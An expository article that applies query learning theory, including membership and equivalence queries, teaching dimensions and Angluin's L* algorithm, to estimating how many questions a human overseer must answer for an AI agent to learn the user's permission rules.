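# How many questions must an overseer answer? Query learning applied to human oversight of AI

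## What counts as a question to an overseer?

Query learning is the part of computational learning theory that studies learners that ask questions. A learner asks a source of correct answers about an unknown rule until it has identified the rule. The central quantity is the number of answers the learner needs. If the source is a person who decides what an AI system should do, the same mathematics describes a constraint on human oversight, since a person can answer only so many questions.

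The framework comes from two papers by the computer scientist Dana Angluin. In 1987 Angluin showed how a learner can reconstruct an unknown finite automaton (a simple machine that accepts some strings of symbols and rejects others) by questioning a teacher. Most later algorithms for working out the behaviour of closed software follow that scheme, according to Ali, Sun and Zhao's survey *Model Learning* (2019). Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) set out six types of question and compared what each can achieve. Angluin cites an earlier system that questioned people, Ehud Shapiro's debugger from the early 1980s, which located errors in a program by asking its author whether statements such as "3 is a member of the list [1, 2]" ought to be true.

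A current example is an AI agent that has to find out what its user permits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by default asked for approval before it ran a command or modified a file. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default on most individual and team plans. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of the approval prompts, many of them probably by reflex.

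Such an agent might use each answer to work out the user's rule, so that it could stop asking. A designer could not install the right rule beforehand, because users differ. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, give the example of a policy that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This policy is too strict for a user who books through a specialist travel service and too permissive for one who never wants the details sent.

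In query learning terms, the agent is the learner and the user is the overseer. The target is the user's actual rule, which sorts every possible action into permitted and forbidden. The learner starts with a concept class, the set of rules it considers possible, and the theory assumes that this set includes the target. After each answer, the learner discards the rules that are inconsistent with it. If the user refuses to let the agent delete a file outside the project folder, the learner discards every rule that permits the deletion. The remaining rules form the version space, and the learner has identified the target when only one is left.

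The assumption about the concept class matters a lot. If the user's rule depends on the time of day but no candidate rule does, the learner can settle on a rule that fits every answer so far and is still wrong.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built a learner of roughly this kind. They asked 205 people which personal data an agent might share in various situations, and trained a system to predict their decisions. With no history from a user, it was right 66.9% of the time, because people's preferences resemble each other. A history of one to four queries improved accuracy by 10.8%, and the full system reached 85.1%. This falls short of identifying anyone's rule exactly, but it shows that a learner can gain a lot from a few answers when it starts with a good estimate of what people want.

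### Two kinds of question

In a membership query, the learner describes one action and the overseer answers yes or no. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole rule, such as "the user permits every command that only reads files", and the overseer either accepts it or returns a counterexample, a case in which the rule gives the wrong answer. Here the counterexample might be a command that reads a file of passwords. Angluin required the learner to succeed whichever counterexamples the overseer returned, however unhelpful. She called a teacher who can answer both kinds of question a "minimally adequate teacher".

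Angluin already doubted that a human expert could fully play this role. It seems reasonable to ask an expert to classify cases, but not to expect correct answers about whether an entire rule is right. Even single cases can be hard to present. A program learning to recognise tumours would have to generate X-ray images with exactly the features in question. A coding agent can present a case more easily, by writing a hypothetical command in one line, but the user must then imagine the circumstances in which the agent would run it.

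Equivalence queries seem closer to practice once a system is in use. In *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) point out that a company goes through the same cycle when it deploys a language model, waits for users to flag bad responses and then revises the model. The deployed model is the hypothesis, and a flagged response is a counterexample. Their version also allows the overseer to accept a hypothesis that is good enough but not exactly right. This suits deployment, where acceptance usually means that users haven't complained.

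The table sorts some common oversight practices in this way. The last column gives the number of different replies the overseer can make, which matters for the calculation that follows.

| Practice | What the overseer decides | Type of query | Possible replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving one action | May the agent do this? | Membership | 2 |
| Flagging a bad output | Does the deployed system go wrong, and on which case? | Equivalence, with the flag as counterexample | One per case, plus acceptance |
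| Comparing two outputs | Is the first better than the second? | Membership, about a pair | 2 |
| Demonstrating | What is the right action here? | Membership in a broad sense: the target's value on one case | One per available action |
| Judging a debate | Is this claim true? | Membership, about the claim | 2 |

Comparisons fit naturally into query learning. In Angluin's own illustration, the target is a set of pairs of poker hands in which the first hand beats the second, so a membership query is a question about which of two hands wins. Research on reward learning, in which a system infers what a person values from what the person does, also offers a way to describe different kinds of feedback in the same terms. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats each piece of feedback as a choice from a set. A comparison is a choice between two courses of behaviour,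 a demonstration is a choice among all possible courses, and pressing the off switch is a choice between halting a robot and letting it carry on.

If the person never errs, each choice narrows the version space in the same way. Let Φ(A) list the features of behaviour A, such as its speed and cost, and let *w* be the unknown weights the person puts on them. If the person prefers A to B, the learner can infer that *w* · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) ≥ 0. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes how comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and uses of the off switch all reduce to inequalities of this form. In practice people do make mistakes, and wrong answers increase the number of questions the learner must ask.

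### The information floor

However cleverly a learner chooses its questions, there is a number of answers below which it cannot go. Write |C| for the number of candidates in the concept class. After *q* yes-or-no answers, the learner has seen one of at most 2^*q* possible sequences of replies. If there are more candidates than sequences, two candidates must produce the same sequence. The learner then ends with the same conclusion for both, and is wrong about one of them. So 2^*q* must be at least |C|, which means that

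*q* ≥ log₂ |C|.

The argument still holds when the learner chooses each question based on earlier replies. Any yes-or-no question splits the version space in two, and in the worst case the answer leaves the larger part, which contains at least half the candidates.

An agent can reach the floor when it is learning a spending limit. Suppose it makes purchases for a user who permits any price up to a fixed limit, which is a whole number of cents between 1 and 2²⁰ (1,048,576 cents, or $10,485.76). The agent first asks whether it may spend $5,242.89, one cent more than half the maximum. Either answer leaves 524,288 candidates, in the upper half of the range if the answer is yes and in the lower half if it is no. The agent then asks about the middle of the remaining range and keeps halving it in this way.

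If the true limit is $50, the first seven answers are all no, which lowers the maximum to $81.92. The answer to the eighth question, about $40.97, is yes. After ten answers the limit lies between $40.97 and $51.20, with 1,024 candidates left, and ten more answers identify it to the cent. Binary search therefore takes 20 answers, and since log₂ 2²⁰ = 20, no other method can guarantee fewer. An agent that worked up one cent at a time could need more than a million.

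The lower bound on the number of questions falls as the number of possible replies to each one grows. If each question has *r* possible replies, the same counting gives *q* ≥ log₂ |C| / log₂ *r*. A demonstration that picks one of 16 actions can give at most as much information as four yes-or-no answers. A counterexample picks one case from all possible cases, so it can in principle give a lot of information, though an unhelpful overseer may return one that gives very little.

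The number of answers a learner needs depends mostly on how much it assumes at the start. Take actions described by 20 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the action deletes something or sends data to another machine. Suppose the user's rule is a conjunction, which requires some attributes to be present, requires others to be absent and ignores the rest. There are 3²⁰ such rules, about 3.5 billion, and the lower bound is 32 answers. If the learner instead allows for every possible rule on the same 20 attributes, there are 2 to the power of 2²⁰ candidates. The lower bound is then 1,048,576 answers, the same as asking about every possible action separately. A learner can also need far more answers than the lower bound, for example when the rule has a single hidden exception.

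Ordinary approval prompts yield much less than one bit per answer. When a user says yes 97% of the time, an answer carries on average at most about 0.19 bits (−0.97 log₂ 0.97 − 0.03 log₂ 0.03). At that rate, it would take around a hundred prompts to provide as much information as the 20 well-chosen questions about the spending limit. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which raises the maximum to about 0.96 bits per answer. The low yield of the individual prompts is unsurprising, since they arise from whatever work the agent is doing and nobody chose them to be informative.

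### What "polynomial" refers to

Learning theorists usually count a concept class as feasible to learn if the number of answers needed is polynomial, meaning bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. That size has several parts, including *n*, the length of a case's description. In the spending example, a price takes 20 binary digits, so *n* is 20. Binary search uses *n* answers, while working up cent by cent can use 2^*n* − 1. If *n* were 40, binary search would use 40 answers, and working up cent by cent could use about a trillion.

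The limit on questions also depends on the size of the target rule, because a rule with 300 clauses should be allowed to take more questions to learn than a rule with three. When the overseer returns counterexamples, the limit usually also depends on the length of the longest one, as in *Complexity of Equivalence and Learning for Multiplicity Tree Automata* (2014).

Two more quantities enter when the learner may be slightly wrong. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed the standard of "probably approximately correct" learning: with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must produce a hypothesis that errs on at most a fraction ε of cases, where the cases come at random from the same source in training and in use. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives the basic bound for a finite class. Any rule in the class that agrees with

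*m* = (1/ε)(ln |C| + ln(1/δ))

random labelled examples will meet the standard. For the spending limit, with ε and δ both at 1%, that comes to 1,847 past purchases that the user has marked as acceptable or not. Cutting the chance of failure to one in 10,000 raises the number only to about 2,300, but cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises it to about 18,500. For this reason the theory measures cost against 1/ε but only against the logarithm of 1/δ. The contrast with 20 chosen questions also shows what a learner gains from choosing, at least in this example.

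These figures exclude computing time. In principle, a learner can list every candidate, strike out those that conflict with the answers and keep one of the rest, so the bound above applies to any finite class. Servedio notes that even the class of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which covers an enormous range of rules, needs only polynomially many examples. But finding a candidate that fits the answers can be computationally intractable.

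A theorem in *How many queries are needed to learn?* (1996) connects the two measures for learners that use membership queries and propose only rules from the class. Subject to a technical condition, a class that needs polynomially many answers but more than polynomial time can exist only if P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. For oversight, the number of answers is the harder limit to overcome, because faster hardware may help a learner that computes too slowly but can't help one that needs a billion answers from a person.

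### Three counts that are easy to confuse

The calculations so far are about how many answers it takes to teach a rule. The overseer has to give these answers only once. After the agent learns the spending limit, it never has to ask about it again unless the user changes it.

Another count is the number of answers an agent needs per unit of time while it works. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that meets a new situation at every step and can ask a mentor to show what they would do. The total number of requests must grow more slowly than the number of steps, so that the rate of asking falls towards zero, but the agent need not learn the mentor's whole policy. The total can keep growing indefinitely. For example, an agent that asked 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in its first million would meet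 the requirement.

Existing permission systems differ in whether they reuse a user's decisions. Among the 21 that Michael and Roesner surveyed, IsolateGPT and GAAP turn a user's decision into a policy and apply it to later requests. Another, PRUDENTIA, prompts the user to override its default policies on every request, so the user's workload does not fall with experience.

The third count is the number of answers it takes to settle one hard claim. In AI safety by debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits that the verifier, a procedure that stands in for the judge, must inspect to decide correctly. If a circuit of 2²⁰ logic gates can compute the answer, 23 bits are enough. *How to Have a Sensitive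 Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) models human judgement as an oracle that answers yes or no, and aims for protocols that consult it rarely. Even these two measures are not interchangeable, because one such judgement may take a person an hour, while a bit of transcript is only a symbol to read.

The 20 answers that fix a spending limit settle every purchase the agent will ever consider. The 23 bits are a similar number, but they settle only one claim. Each new claim needs its own, so a thousand claims of that size could take 23,000 bits.

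## Which rules can be learned from yes-or-no answers alone?

Binary search finds a spending limit quickly because some price always splits the remaining possible limits in half. Several other kinds of rule can also be learned from membership queries alone, because the learner can find questions that are just as informative. For others, including some that are simple to state, no such question exists, and the overseer may have to answer about every case.

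### Rules that take one question per feature

Suppose a user lets a coding agent run a command only if certain safeguards are in place, such as a backup or a passing test suite. If there are *n* possible safeguards and the agent doesn't know which ones the user requires, there are 2^*n* candidate rules, so no method can guarantee finding the right one with fewer than *n* yes-or-no answers. The agent starts with every safeguard in place, which all the candidate rules permit, and asks whether it could still run the command without the backup. If the user says no, the rule requires a backup. The agent then restores the backup, drops the next safeguard and asks again. After *n* questions it knows the rule.

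If only a few safeguards matter, the agent can drop many at once. Suppose there are 1,000 safeguards and the user requires at most three. The agent first asks about a command with no safeguards at all. If the answer is no, it asks about a command that lacks only the first 500. A second no means that at least one of those 500 is necessary, while a yes clears all of them. Ten halvings identify one required safeguard. The agent keeps that one in place and repeats the search among the others, so it needs at most 33 questions. Counting the possible sets of required safeguards shows that any method needs at least 28 in the worst case.

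*Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017) traces this method to Robert Dorfman's 1943 paper on testing American recruits for syphilis. A laboratory could mix blood samples from many men and test the mixture, and a negative result would clear them all. If at most *d* of *n* people are positive, the number of tests grows in proportion to *d* log *n*.

Parity rules also take few questions to learn, although they look much harder. A parity rule has a hidden list of attributes and permits an action if an odd number of them are present. Changing any listed attribute reverses the verdict, whatever the others are. But the learner can ask about *n* actions that each have a single, different attribute, and a yes means that the attribute is on the list. Few people would want such a rule, but it shows that a rule can be erratic and still easy to learn. *On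 the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) proves a general result about classes with this kind of structure. For parity, it means that any question whose answer the learner can't already predict eliminates half of the remaining candidates.

### One exception among a million cases

Now suppose the user permits every combination of *n* yes-or-no attributes except one. There are again 2^*n* candidates, one for each possible exception, so the information floor is again *n*. But the learner may need 2^*n* − 1 questions. Angluin proved this by imagining an adversary who answers the questions without choosing the exception in advance. Whenever the learner asks about a combination, the adversary replies that it is permitted. This eliminates only one candidate, because the exception could still be any combination the learner hasn't asked about. With 20 attributes, the learner must ask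 1,048,575 questions to narrow the candidates to one.

The adversary shows the worst case, but an honest user with a randomly placed exception is not much easier to learn from. The learner still needs about 524,000 questions on average. If it stops after 10,000 and guesses, it has less than a 1% chance of being right.

Real exceptions are often less specific than this. A user might forbid any action that combines three particular attributes, such as deleting files, on a live system, without a backup. If all combinations of attributes are equally likely, the ban covers one action in eight, so the learner finds a forbidden action after about eight random questions. It can then change one attribute at a time to see which ones matter, which takes 20 more questions. Each attribute added to the ban roughly doubles the number of random questions needed, so the search takes about 1,000 questions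 on average for ten attributes and about a million for all 20.

This is a problem for oversight because the rare forbidden cases may be the ones that matter most. Random examples don't solve it. Angluin showed that a learner can meet the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard on this kind of class with a number of examples that grows only linearly with *n*, but the learner can do so without ever finding the exception. If the forbidden action comes up in fewer than 1% of cases, a rule that permits everything has an error rate below 1%. Judging a rule by its error rate is reasonable when all mistakes are about equally harmful, but not when the one mistake is to wipe a company's database. An overseer who knows of such an exception would do better to volunteer it than to wait for the learner to ask.

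Rules about sequences can hide an exception in the same way. A combination lock that opens for a single sequence of *n* binary digits is a finite automaton with *n* + 2 states: the starting state, one state after each correct digit, and a dead state after any mistake. A learner who can only ask whether a complete sequence opens the lock may have to try 2^*n* − 1 sequences. A 20-digit lock has only 22 states but may require more than a million questions, so a rule can have a very short description and still be infeasible to learn. An agent's actions could have the same structure if each step were harmless alone and only one particular series of steps did damage.

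The problem is hard because the overseer can't give partial answers. If the overseer could tell the learner whether the first few digits were correct, the learner could open the lock with 20 questions.

### What separates the easy classes from the hard ones

The safeguards and the single exception have the same number of candidates, so the information floor can't explain why they differ. Hayashi, Matsumoto and colleagues, in *Uniform Characterizations of Polynomial-query Learnabilities*, explain the difference by whether good questions are available. A question is good if it eliminates a substantial fraction of the candidates whatever the answer. When the learner knows how large the target rule is, it can succeed with polynomially many answers if and only if every group of two or more candidates has a good question, where the fraction may shrink only polynomially. A question about a safeguard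 eliminates half the candidates, while a question about a possible exception may eliminate only one in 2^*n*.

Goldman and Kearns proposed the *teaching dimension* as a single number that measures how hard a class is. It assumes that the overseer knows the target and picks the cases, instead of waiting for questions. The teaching dimension is the smallest number of labelled cases that rules out every other candidate when the target is the hardest one to teach. To teach a spending limit of $50, for example, the overseer needs two cases: $50.00, which the rule permits, and $50.01, which it forbids. A learner that asks its own questions needs at least as many for the hardest target, because its questions and their answers must also rule out every other candidate.

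The teaching dimension can, however, be far lower than the number of questions a learner needs. If every candidate rule has exactly one exception, the overseer can teach the rule with a single case, by pointing to the exception, but the learner still needs 2^*n* − 1 questions to find it. Adding the rule that permits everything to the class raises the teaching dimension from one to 2^*n*. To teach that rule, the overseer must show that every case is permitted, since any case left out might be the exception. Goldman and Kearns proved that whenever the teaching dimension has its highest possible value, one less than the number of candidates, removing a single candidate brings it down to one.

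*Generalized Teaching Dimensions and the Query Complexity of Learning* (Hegedüs, 1995) corrected the measure by also considering patterns of answers that no candidate would produce in full. For each way of labelling all the cases yes or no, there is a smallest set of cases on which at most one candidate agrees with the labels. The *extended teaching dimension* is the size of that set for the labelling that requires the largest one. When the rule has a single exception, that labelling marks every case as ordinary, which is how Angluin's adversary answers. The learner must then ask about all cases but one before a single candidate is left.

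A small extended teaching dimension guarantees that a learner can succeed. The learner labels each case as the majority of the remaining candidates do, finds the small set of cases for that labelling, and asks about every case in it. If every answer agrees with the majority, at most one candidate is left. If any answer disagrees, at least half of the candidates are wrong and the learner discards them. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, the number of questions lies between *E* and *E* times log₂ |C|, rounded up, where *E* is the extended teaching dimension and |C| is the initial number of candidates.

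For the spending limit, *E* is 2, so the guarantee is 40 questions, while binary search needs 20. For 20 safeguards, the guarantee is 400, but the learner needs only 20. Bshouty gives a tighter upper limit that Moshkov proved, 2*E* log₂ |C| / log₂ *E*. For some classes, no limit of a lower order is possible. The extended teaching dimension therefore separates feasible classes from infeasible ones, but it doesn't predict the exact number of questions.

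*How many queries are needed to learn?* (1996), by Lisa Hellerstein and colleagues, gave a similar test for learners that may also ask equivalence queries about rules in the class. The test uses *certificates*, which are sets of labelled cases that prove that no candidate fits. Suppose a user permits a command with a backup and a log entry, and another with a backup and a passing test, but forbids one with a backup alone. No list of required safeguards can produce these three answers. Both permitted commands must have every safeguard on the list, and the backup is the only one they share, so the list would also permit the command with a backup alone. A learner can use a certificate like this to discover that it started with the wrong concept class.

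A class is learnable with polynomially many queries of both kinds if and only if every labelling outside it has a certificate of polynomial size, under a definition that accounts for differences in the size of rules. Arias, Feigelson and colleagues (2006), in *Polynomial Certificates for Propositional Classes*, give an example that can be restated in terms of safeguards. Suppose the learner assumes that the user permits a command if it has every safeguard on at least one of three lists, but there are really four lists. Ten cases form a certificate that the assumption is wrong. Four are permitted commands, each with exactly the safeguards on one list. The other six are forbidden commands, one for each pair of lists, with only the safeguards that the pair shares. If three lists were enough, two of the permitted commands would have to satisfy the same list. The command with only their shared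 safeguards would then satisfy it too, but the user forbids that command.

*A New Abstract Combinatorial Dimension for Exact Learning via Queries* describes the extended teaching dimension as roughly the larger of the teaching dimension and the certificate size. The table compares the measures for 20 yes-or-no attributes, or for 2²⁰ possible prices for the spending limit. The last row is the previous section's conjunction, which can also require attributes to be absent.

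| Class of rules | Information floor | Teaching dimension | Largest certificate needed | Extended teaching dimension | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Required safeguards | 20 | 20 | 3 | 20 | 20 |
| Parity | 20 | 20 | 3 | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly one exception | 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 |
| At most one exception | 21 | 1,048,576 | 2 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
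| Conjunction | 32 | 21 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 |

The class of rules with at most one exception has small certificates, since any two exceptions prove that no candidate fits. This class becomes easy to learn once the overseer can return counterexamples. The conjunction is hard to learn because it may fix the value of all 20 attributes and so permit only one action, which the learner must find.

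### Few answers, but a lot of computing

These counts assume that the learner can work out which question to ask. Bshouty reviews results showing that finding a strategy that uses the fewest possible questions is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless P = NP. A simpler strategy is to always ask the question that splits the remaining candidates most evenly. This takes at most ln |C| times the fewest possible questions, or about 14 times for 2²⁰ candidates. But the learner must still go through the list of candidates, which is impossible in practice if there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

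Bshouty, Cleve and colleagues asked in *Oracles and Queries That Are Sufficient for Exact Learning* (1996) how much computing power would remove this obstacle. They gave the learner an NP oracle, an imaginary device that instantly determines whether a problem has a solution, for any problem whose solutions are easy to check. For example, the learner could use it to check whether any small rule fits all the answers so far. According to Tamon's summary in *Learning with the Aid of an Oracle* (2014), if a learner with unlimited computing power can learn a class from polynomially many membership queries, a learner with an NP oracle can also learn it from polynomially many, in expected polynomial time. The method uses random choices, and the version without them needs a more powerful oracle.

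Without such a device, learning can still take too much computation. In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, Angluin and Kharitonov showed that if certain problems used in cryptography, such as inverting RSA encryption, are intractable, then no polynomial-time learner can predict polynomial-size Boolean formulas, even with membership queries.

### Starting from approved examples

The conjunction in the table takes 1,048,575 questions because the learner may need nearly all of them to find one action the user permits. If the learner starts with one approved action, 20 questions are enough. It changes one attribute of that action at a time, and a no means the rule requires that attribute's original value. An agent in use will often have approved actions in the log of its past work.

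Valiant's 1984 paper is usually credited with the PAC model, but *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) points out that Valiant's model was different. In his model, the learner sees random examples, all of them permitted cases, and may also ask membership queries. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must produce a rule that permits nothing forbidden and covers all but a fraction ε of the permitted cases, weighted by how often they come up. The number of examples and queries must be polynomial in *n*, 1/ε and 1/δ. An agent following such a rule might sometimes ask for permission it didn't need, but it would never take a forbidden action.

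Hanneke and colleagues showed that a class is learnable in this model if and only if it meets the following condition. For every set S of cases that at least one candidate permits in full, there must be a plan of polynomially many questions, each of which may depend on the earlier answers. Whenever the answers come from a candidate that permits all of S, every candidate consistent with those answers must also permit all of S. They call the plan an *adaptive-query compression scheme*, because a short record of questions and answers takes the place of S, however large S is.

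The condition also gives a learning method. The learner collects approved examples, carries out the plan for them and permits only the cases that all the remaining candidates permit. The user's true rule is one of those candidates, so the learner can't permit anything that the user forbids. The learned rule also works on new cases, because the learner can output only a limited number of rules. Each of the *q* questions is about one of 2^*n* cases and has two answers, so there are at most 2^(*q*(*n* + 1)) complete records of questions and answers. The number of examples and questions needed is at most proportional to (*nq* + log(1/δ))/ε.

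The class with at most one exception fails the condition. If S contains half a million actions, the learner must check that none of them is the exception, and each question can rule out only one. A PAC learner can handle this class by permitting everything, but in Valiant's model that counts as a failure, since the rule might permit a forbidden action.

Other classes of rules can be learned only with questions. Suppose a user permits an action if a weighted total of its cost and risk stays below some limit, but the learner knows neither the weights nor the limit. On a chart of cost against risk, a straight line separates the permitted actions from the forbidden ones. Without questions, the learner can safely permit only the points inside the polygon spanned by the approved examples. If the approved actions all lie along an arc, new ones will almost never fall inside the polygon, and the learner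 will keep rejecting them however many examples it sees.

A learner that can ask questions can draw a triangle around the examples and ask about its three corners. If the user permits all three, the user also permits everything inside the triangle, because a straight boundary can't cut into a triangle without cutting off a corner. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the learner can always find a suitable triangle by trying one for each corner of the polygon. They extend the method to rules with *d* graded quantities. The number of questions then grows roughly as *d*³, and only logarithmically as the allowed error shrinks.

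Membership queries don't change which classes are learnable in the PAC model, although they can reduce the number of examples or the computing time needed. They do change which classes are learnable in Valiant's model, because the learner there may permit a case only when every remaining candidate rule permits it. Approved examples can't rule out a very restrictive candidate that permits those examples and little else. A yes about a case outside the examples can rule out such candidates and so let the learner permit more cases.

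The triangle method requires asking about intermediate cases, such as an action with half an attribute. If the actions have only yes-or-no attributes, no such cases exist, and a weighted total can single out any one combination as forbidden, which brings back the hidden exception. Hanneke and colleagues show that weighted rules are then no longer learnable in Valiant's model.

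## How many answers does a counterexample save?

A single counterexample can reveal a hidden exception that a learner might otherwise find only by asking about every action in turn. Suppose the user permits every combination of 20 attributes, with at most one exception. The learner proposes the rule that permits everything. If the user objects, the only possible counterexample is the exception itself, so one answer identifies what could take more than a million answers to find by asking about one combination at a time.

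With most rules, a counterexample reveals less because it includes details irrelevant to the user's objection. If an agent held six permissions when it did something unacceptable, perhaps only two of them mattered. The learner can identify those two by asking yes-or-no questions.

### Forbidden combinations of permissions

Suppose an agent can hold any of *n* permissions, such as reading customer records or sending data over the network. The user forbids certain combinations, and therefore also any larger set that contains one of them. Such a rule is called a *monotone DNF formula*. DNF, or disjunctive normal form, is a series of "and" conditions joined by "or", and "monotone" means that "not" never appears.

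Angluin adapted a method of Valiant's to learn such rules. The learner keeps a list of forbidden combinations, which is empty at first, and repeats four steps:

1. The learner proposes that the user forbids exactly those sets that contain a combination on the list. If the user accepts, the learner stops.
2. Otherwise the user returns a counterexample, which is a set of permissions that the user forbids but the proposed rule allows.
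3. The learner takes one permission out of this set and asks whether the user would still forbid the rest. If so, the permission stays out. If not, the learner puts it back. It does this once for each permission in the set.
4. The learner adds what is left to its list.

The list contains only combinations that the user forbids, so the proposed rule is never too strict, and every counterexample is a violation that the rule missed. After step 3, removing any remaining permission would make the set acceptable, so the set is exactly one of the user's combinations. It is also new, because the counterexample contained no combination already on the list. If the user has *t* combinations, the learner therefore needs *t* + 1 proposals, including the one that the user accepts, and at most *n* × *t* questions.

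For example, an agent might be granted any of six permissions: reading customer records, using the network, deleting files, working on the live system, installing software and running unattended. The user forbids an agent to have both records and network access, or to delete files on the live system while unattended. The learner first proposes that nothing is forbidden. The user replies that an agent must not have the records, network, deletion and installation permissions all at once.

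The learner asks about the same set without records. The user would allow it, so records go back in, and the network goes back in for the same reason. The user would still forbid the set without deletion, and also without installation, so both stay out. These four questions reduce the counterexample to records and network.

The learner proposes this one combination. The user now objects to an agent that has everything except the network, and five more questions reduce that set to deletion, the live system and running unattended. The user accepts the third proposal. The learner has used three proposals and nine questions to find one rule among the 7,828,354 possible rules of this form on six permissions.

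The learner needs fewer questions to shrink a counterexample if each combination is small. When no combination involves more than three of 1,000 permissions, repeated halving takes about 33 questions instead of as many as 1,000, as it did for the required safeguards.

### The same rule without counterexamples

To show that the counterexamples are essential, Angluin constructed a class of rules in which one forbidden combination is hard to find. Suppose there are 15 pairs of permissions, and the user forbids an agent to hold both members of any pair, such as creating a payment and approving it. The user also forbids one secret combination made up of one permission from each pair, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 candidates.

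Even if the learner knows all the pairs, it gets little information from yes-or-no questions. The user forbids any set that contains a complete pair, whatever the secret combination is. If a set contains no complete pair and leaves out some pair altogether, the user permits it, because it can't contain the secret combination. The only useful questions are about sets with exactly one permission from each pair, and the user forbids such a set only if it is the secret combination. Each "yes, that's allowed" eliminates one candidate, so the learner may need 32,767 questions.

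The same learner needs only one counterexample. It proposes the 15 pairs as the complete rule, and the user has to return the secret combination, because that is the only set that the user forbids and the proposal allows. A learner that knows nothing about the pairs can use the general algorithm. Since *n* is 30 and *t* is 16, it needs 17 proposals and at most 480 questions. The true maximum is somewhat lower, because no counterexample after the first round can include all 30 permissions.

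The saving disappears if the user only says that a proposal is wrong without showing where. Angluin proved that the learner may then still need 32,767 queries, even if it can also ask about single sets. Rejecting a proposed secret combination eliminates only that combination. An overseer's general complaint about a system can therefore be far less useful than one specific case in which it went wrong.

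Responding to a proposal also takes more work than answering a question about one set, so 17 proposals and 480 questions are more work than 497 yes-or-no answers. But each proposal would have to be about 1,900 times as hard as a question before the 32,767 questions became less work overall.

### Rules with memory

Some rules depend on what the agent did earlier. Suppose the user requires a fresh review before every deployment, so each review covers only one deployment. To check whether the agent followed this rule, we only need to track three states: there is no unused review, there is one, or the agent has already broken the rule. The rule is therefore a finite automaton with three states.

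*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L*, an algorithm that learns any finite automaton from membership and equivalence queries. The learner can't see the states, but it can use a membership query to ask whether the user would permit a particular sequence of actions. Two histories lead to the same state if the user would give both the same verdict whatever the agent did next, so the learner compares histories by trying out continuations. It records the answers in a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation.

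The run below follows a version of L* in the University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*. The learner starts with one column, which records the verdict on the history as it stands. It asks about doing nothing, a review alone and a deployment alone. The user permits the first two and forbids the deployment. A deployment therefore leads to a new state, so the learner asks about a deployment followed by a review and a deployment followed by another. The user forbids both.

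The overseer's answers so far do not distinguish a review from doing nothing, so the learner proposes a two-state automaton in which reviews make no difference and any deployment breaks the rule.

The user returns the sequence "review, deploy", which the true rule permits. The learner had treated a review as the same as doing nothing, but a deployment is acceptable after a review and not after doing nothing. The learner therefore makes "review" a separate state and adds a column for what happens if a deployment follows. Five more questions complete the table.

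| History | Does the user permit it? | And if a deployment follows? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Yes | No | No unused review |
| Review | Yes | Yes | Unused review |
| Deploy | No | No | Rule broken |
| Review, review | Yes | Yes | Unused review |
| Review, deploy | Yes | No | No unused review |
| Deploy, review | No | No | Rule broken |
| Deploy, deploy | No | No | Rule broken |

The top three rows are the states, and the other four show where a further action leads from "review" and from "deploy". For example, the row for "review, deploy" matches the row for "nothing yet", so a deployment uses up the review. The user accepts this automaton, which took the learner two proposals and ten questions.

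A counterexample might be a log of 1,000 actions, and the learner must find where its hypothesis went wrong. It can pick any point in the log, replace the actions before it with the short history that represents the state its hypothesis has reached, and ask the user about the resulting sequence. The user gives the true verdict if nothing is replaced, and the hypothesis's wrong verdict if everything is. The verdict therefore changes somewhere in between, and binary search finds that point in about ten questions. At that step, the hypothesis has merged two states that are distinct under the rule. Isberner and Steffen (2014), in *An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning*, credit this refinement to Rivest and Schapire.

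Each counterexample adds at least one state to the table, and the table can never have more states than the smallest automaton for the rule. With *m* states, *k* kinds of action and counterexamples of at most *n* actions, the University of Oxford notes derive a limit of *m* proposals and

*m*²(1 + *k*) + *m* log₂ *n*

yes-or-no questions. For the review rule, this gives three proposals and 30 questions.

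The limit is also low for the 20-digit combination lock, which has 22 states and can take more than a million questions to learn without proposals. L* first proposes that no sequence opens the lock, and the only possible counterexample is the code. If no later counterexample is longer than 32 digits, L* needs at most 22 proposals and 1,562 questions.

For a person, though, a polynomial number of questions can still be too many. A rule with 50 states and ten kinds of action could take 50 proposals and about 28,000 questions if counterexamples are 1,000 actions long. At ten seconds per answer, that is about 78 hours of work, and questions about long sequences would probably take longer. Fisman's *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* reports that L* has many applications in system design and verification. In those fields, software can often answer the learner's questions, so fatigue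 isn't a concern.

### Counterexamples without questions

Angluin (1990), in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, proved that a learner can fail badly if it asks no yes-or-no questions and only revises its rule after each counterexample. The overseer may return counterexamples that rule out almost none of the remaining candidates.

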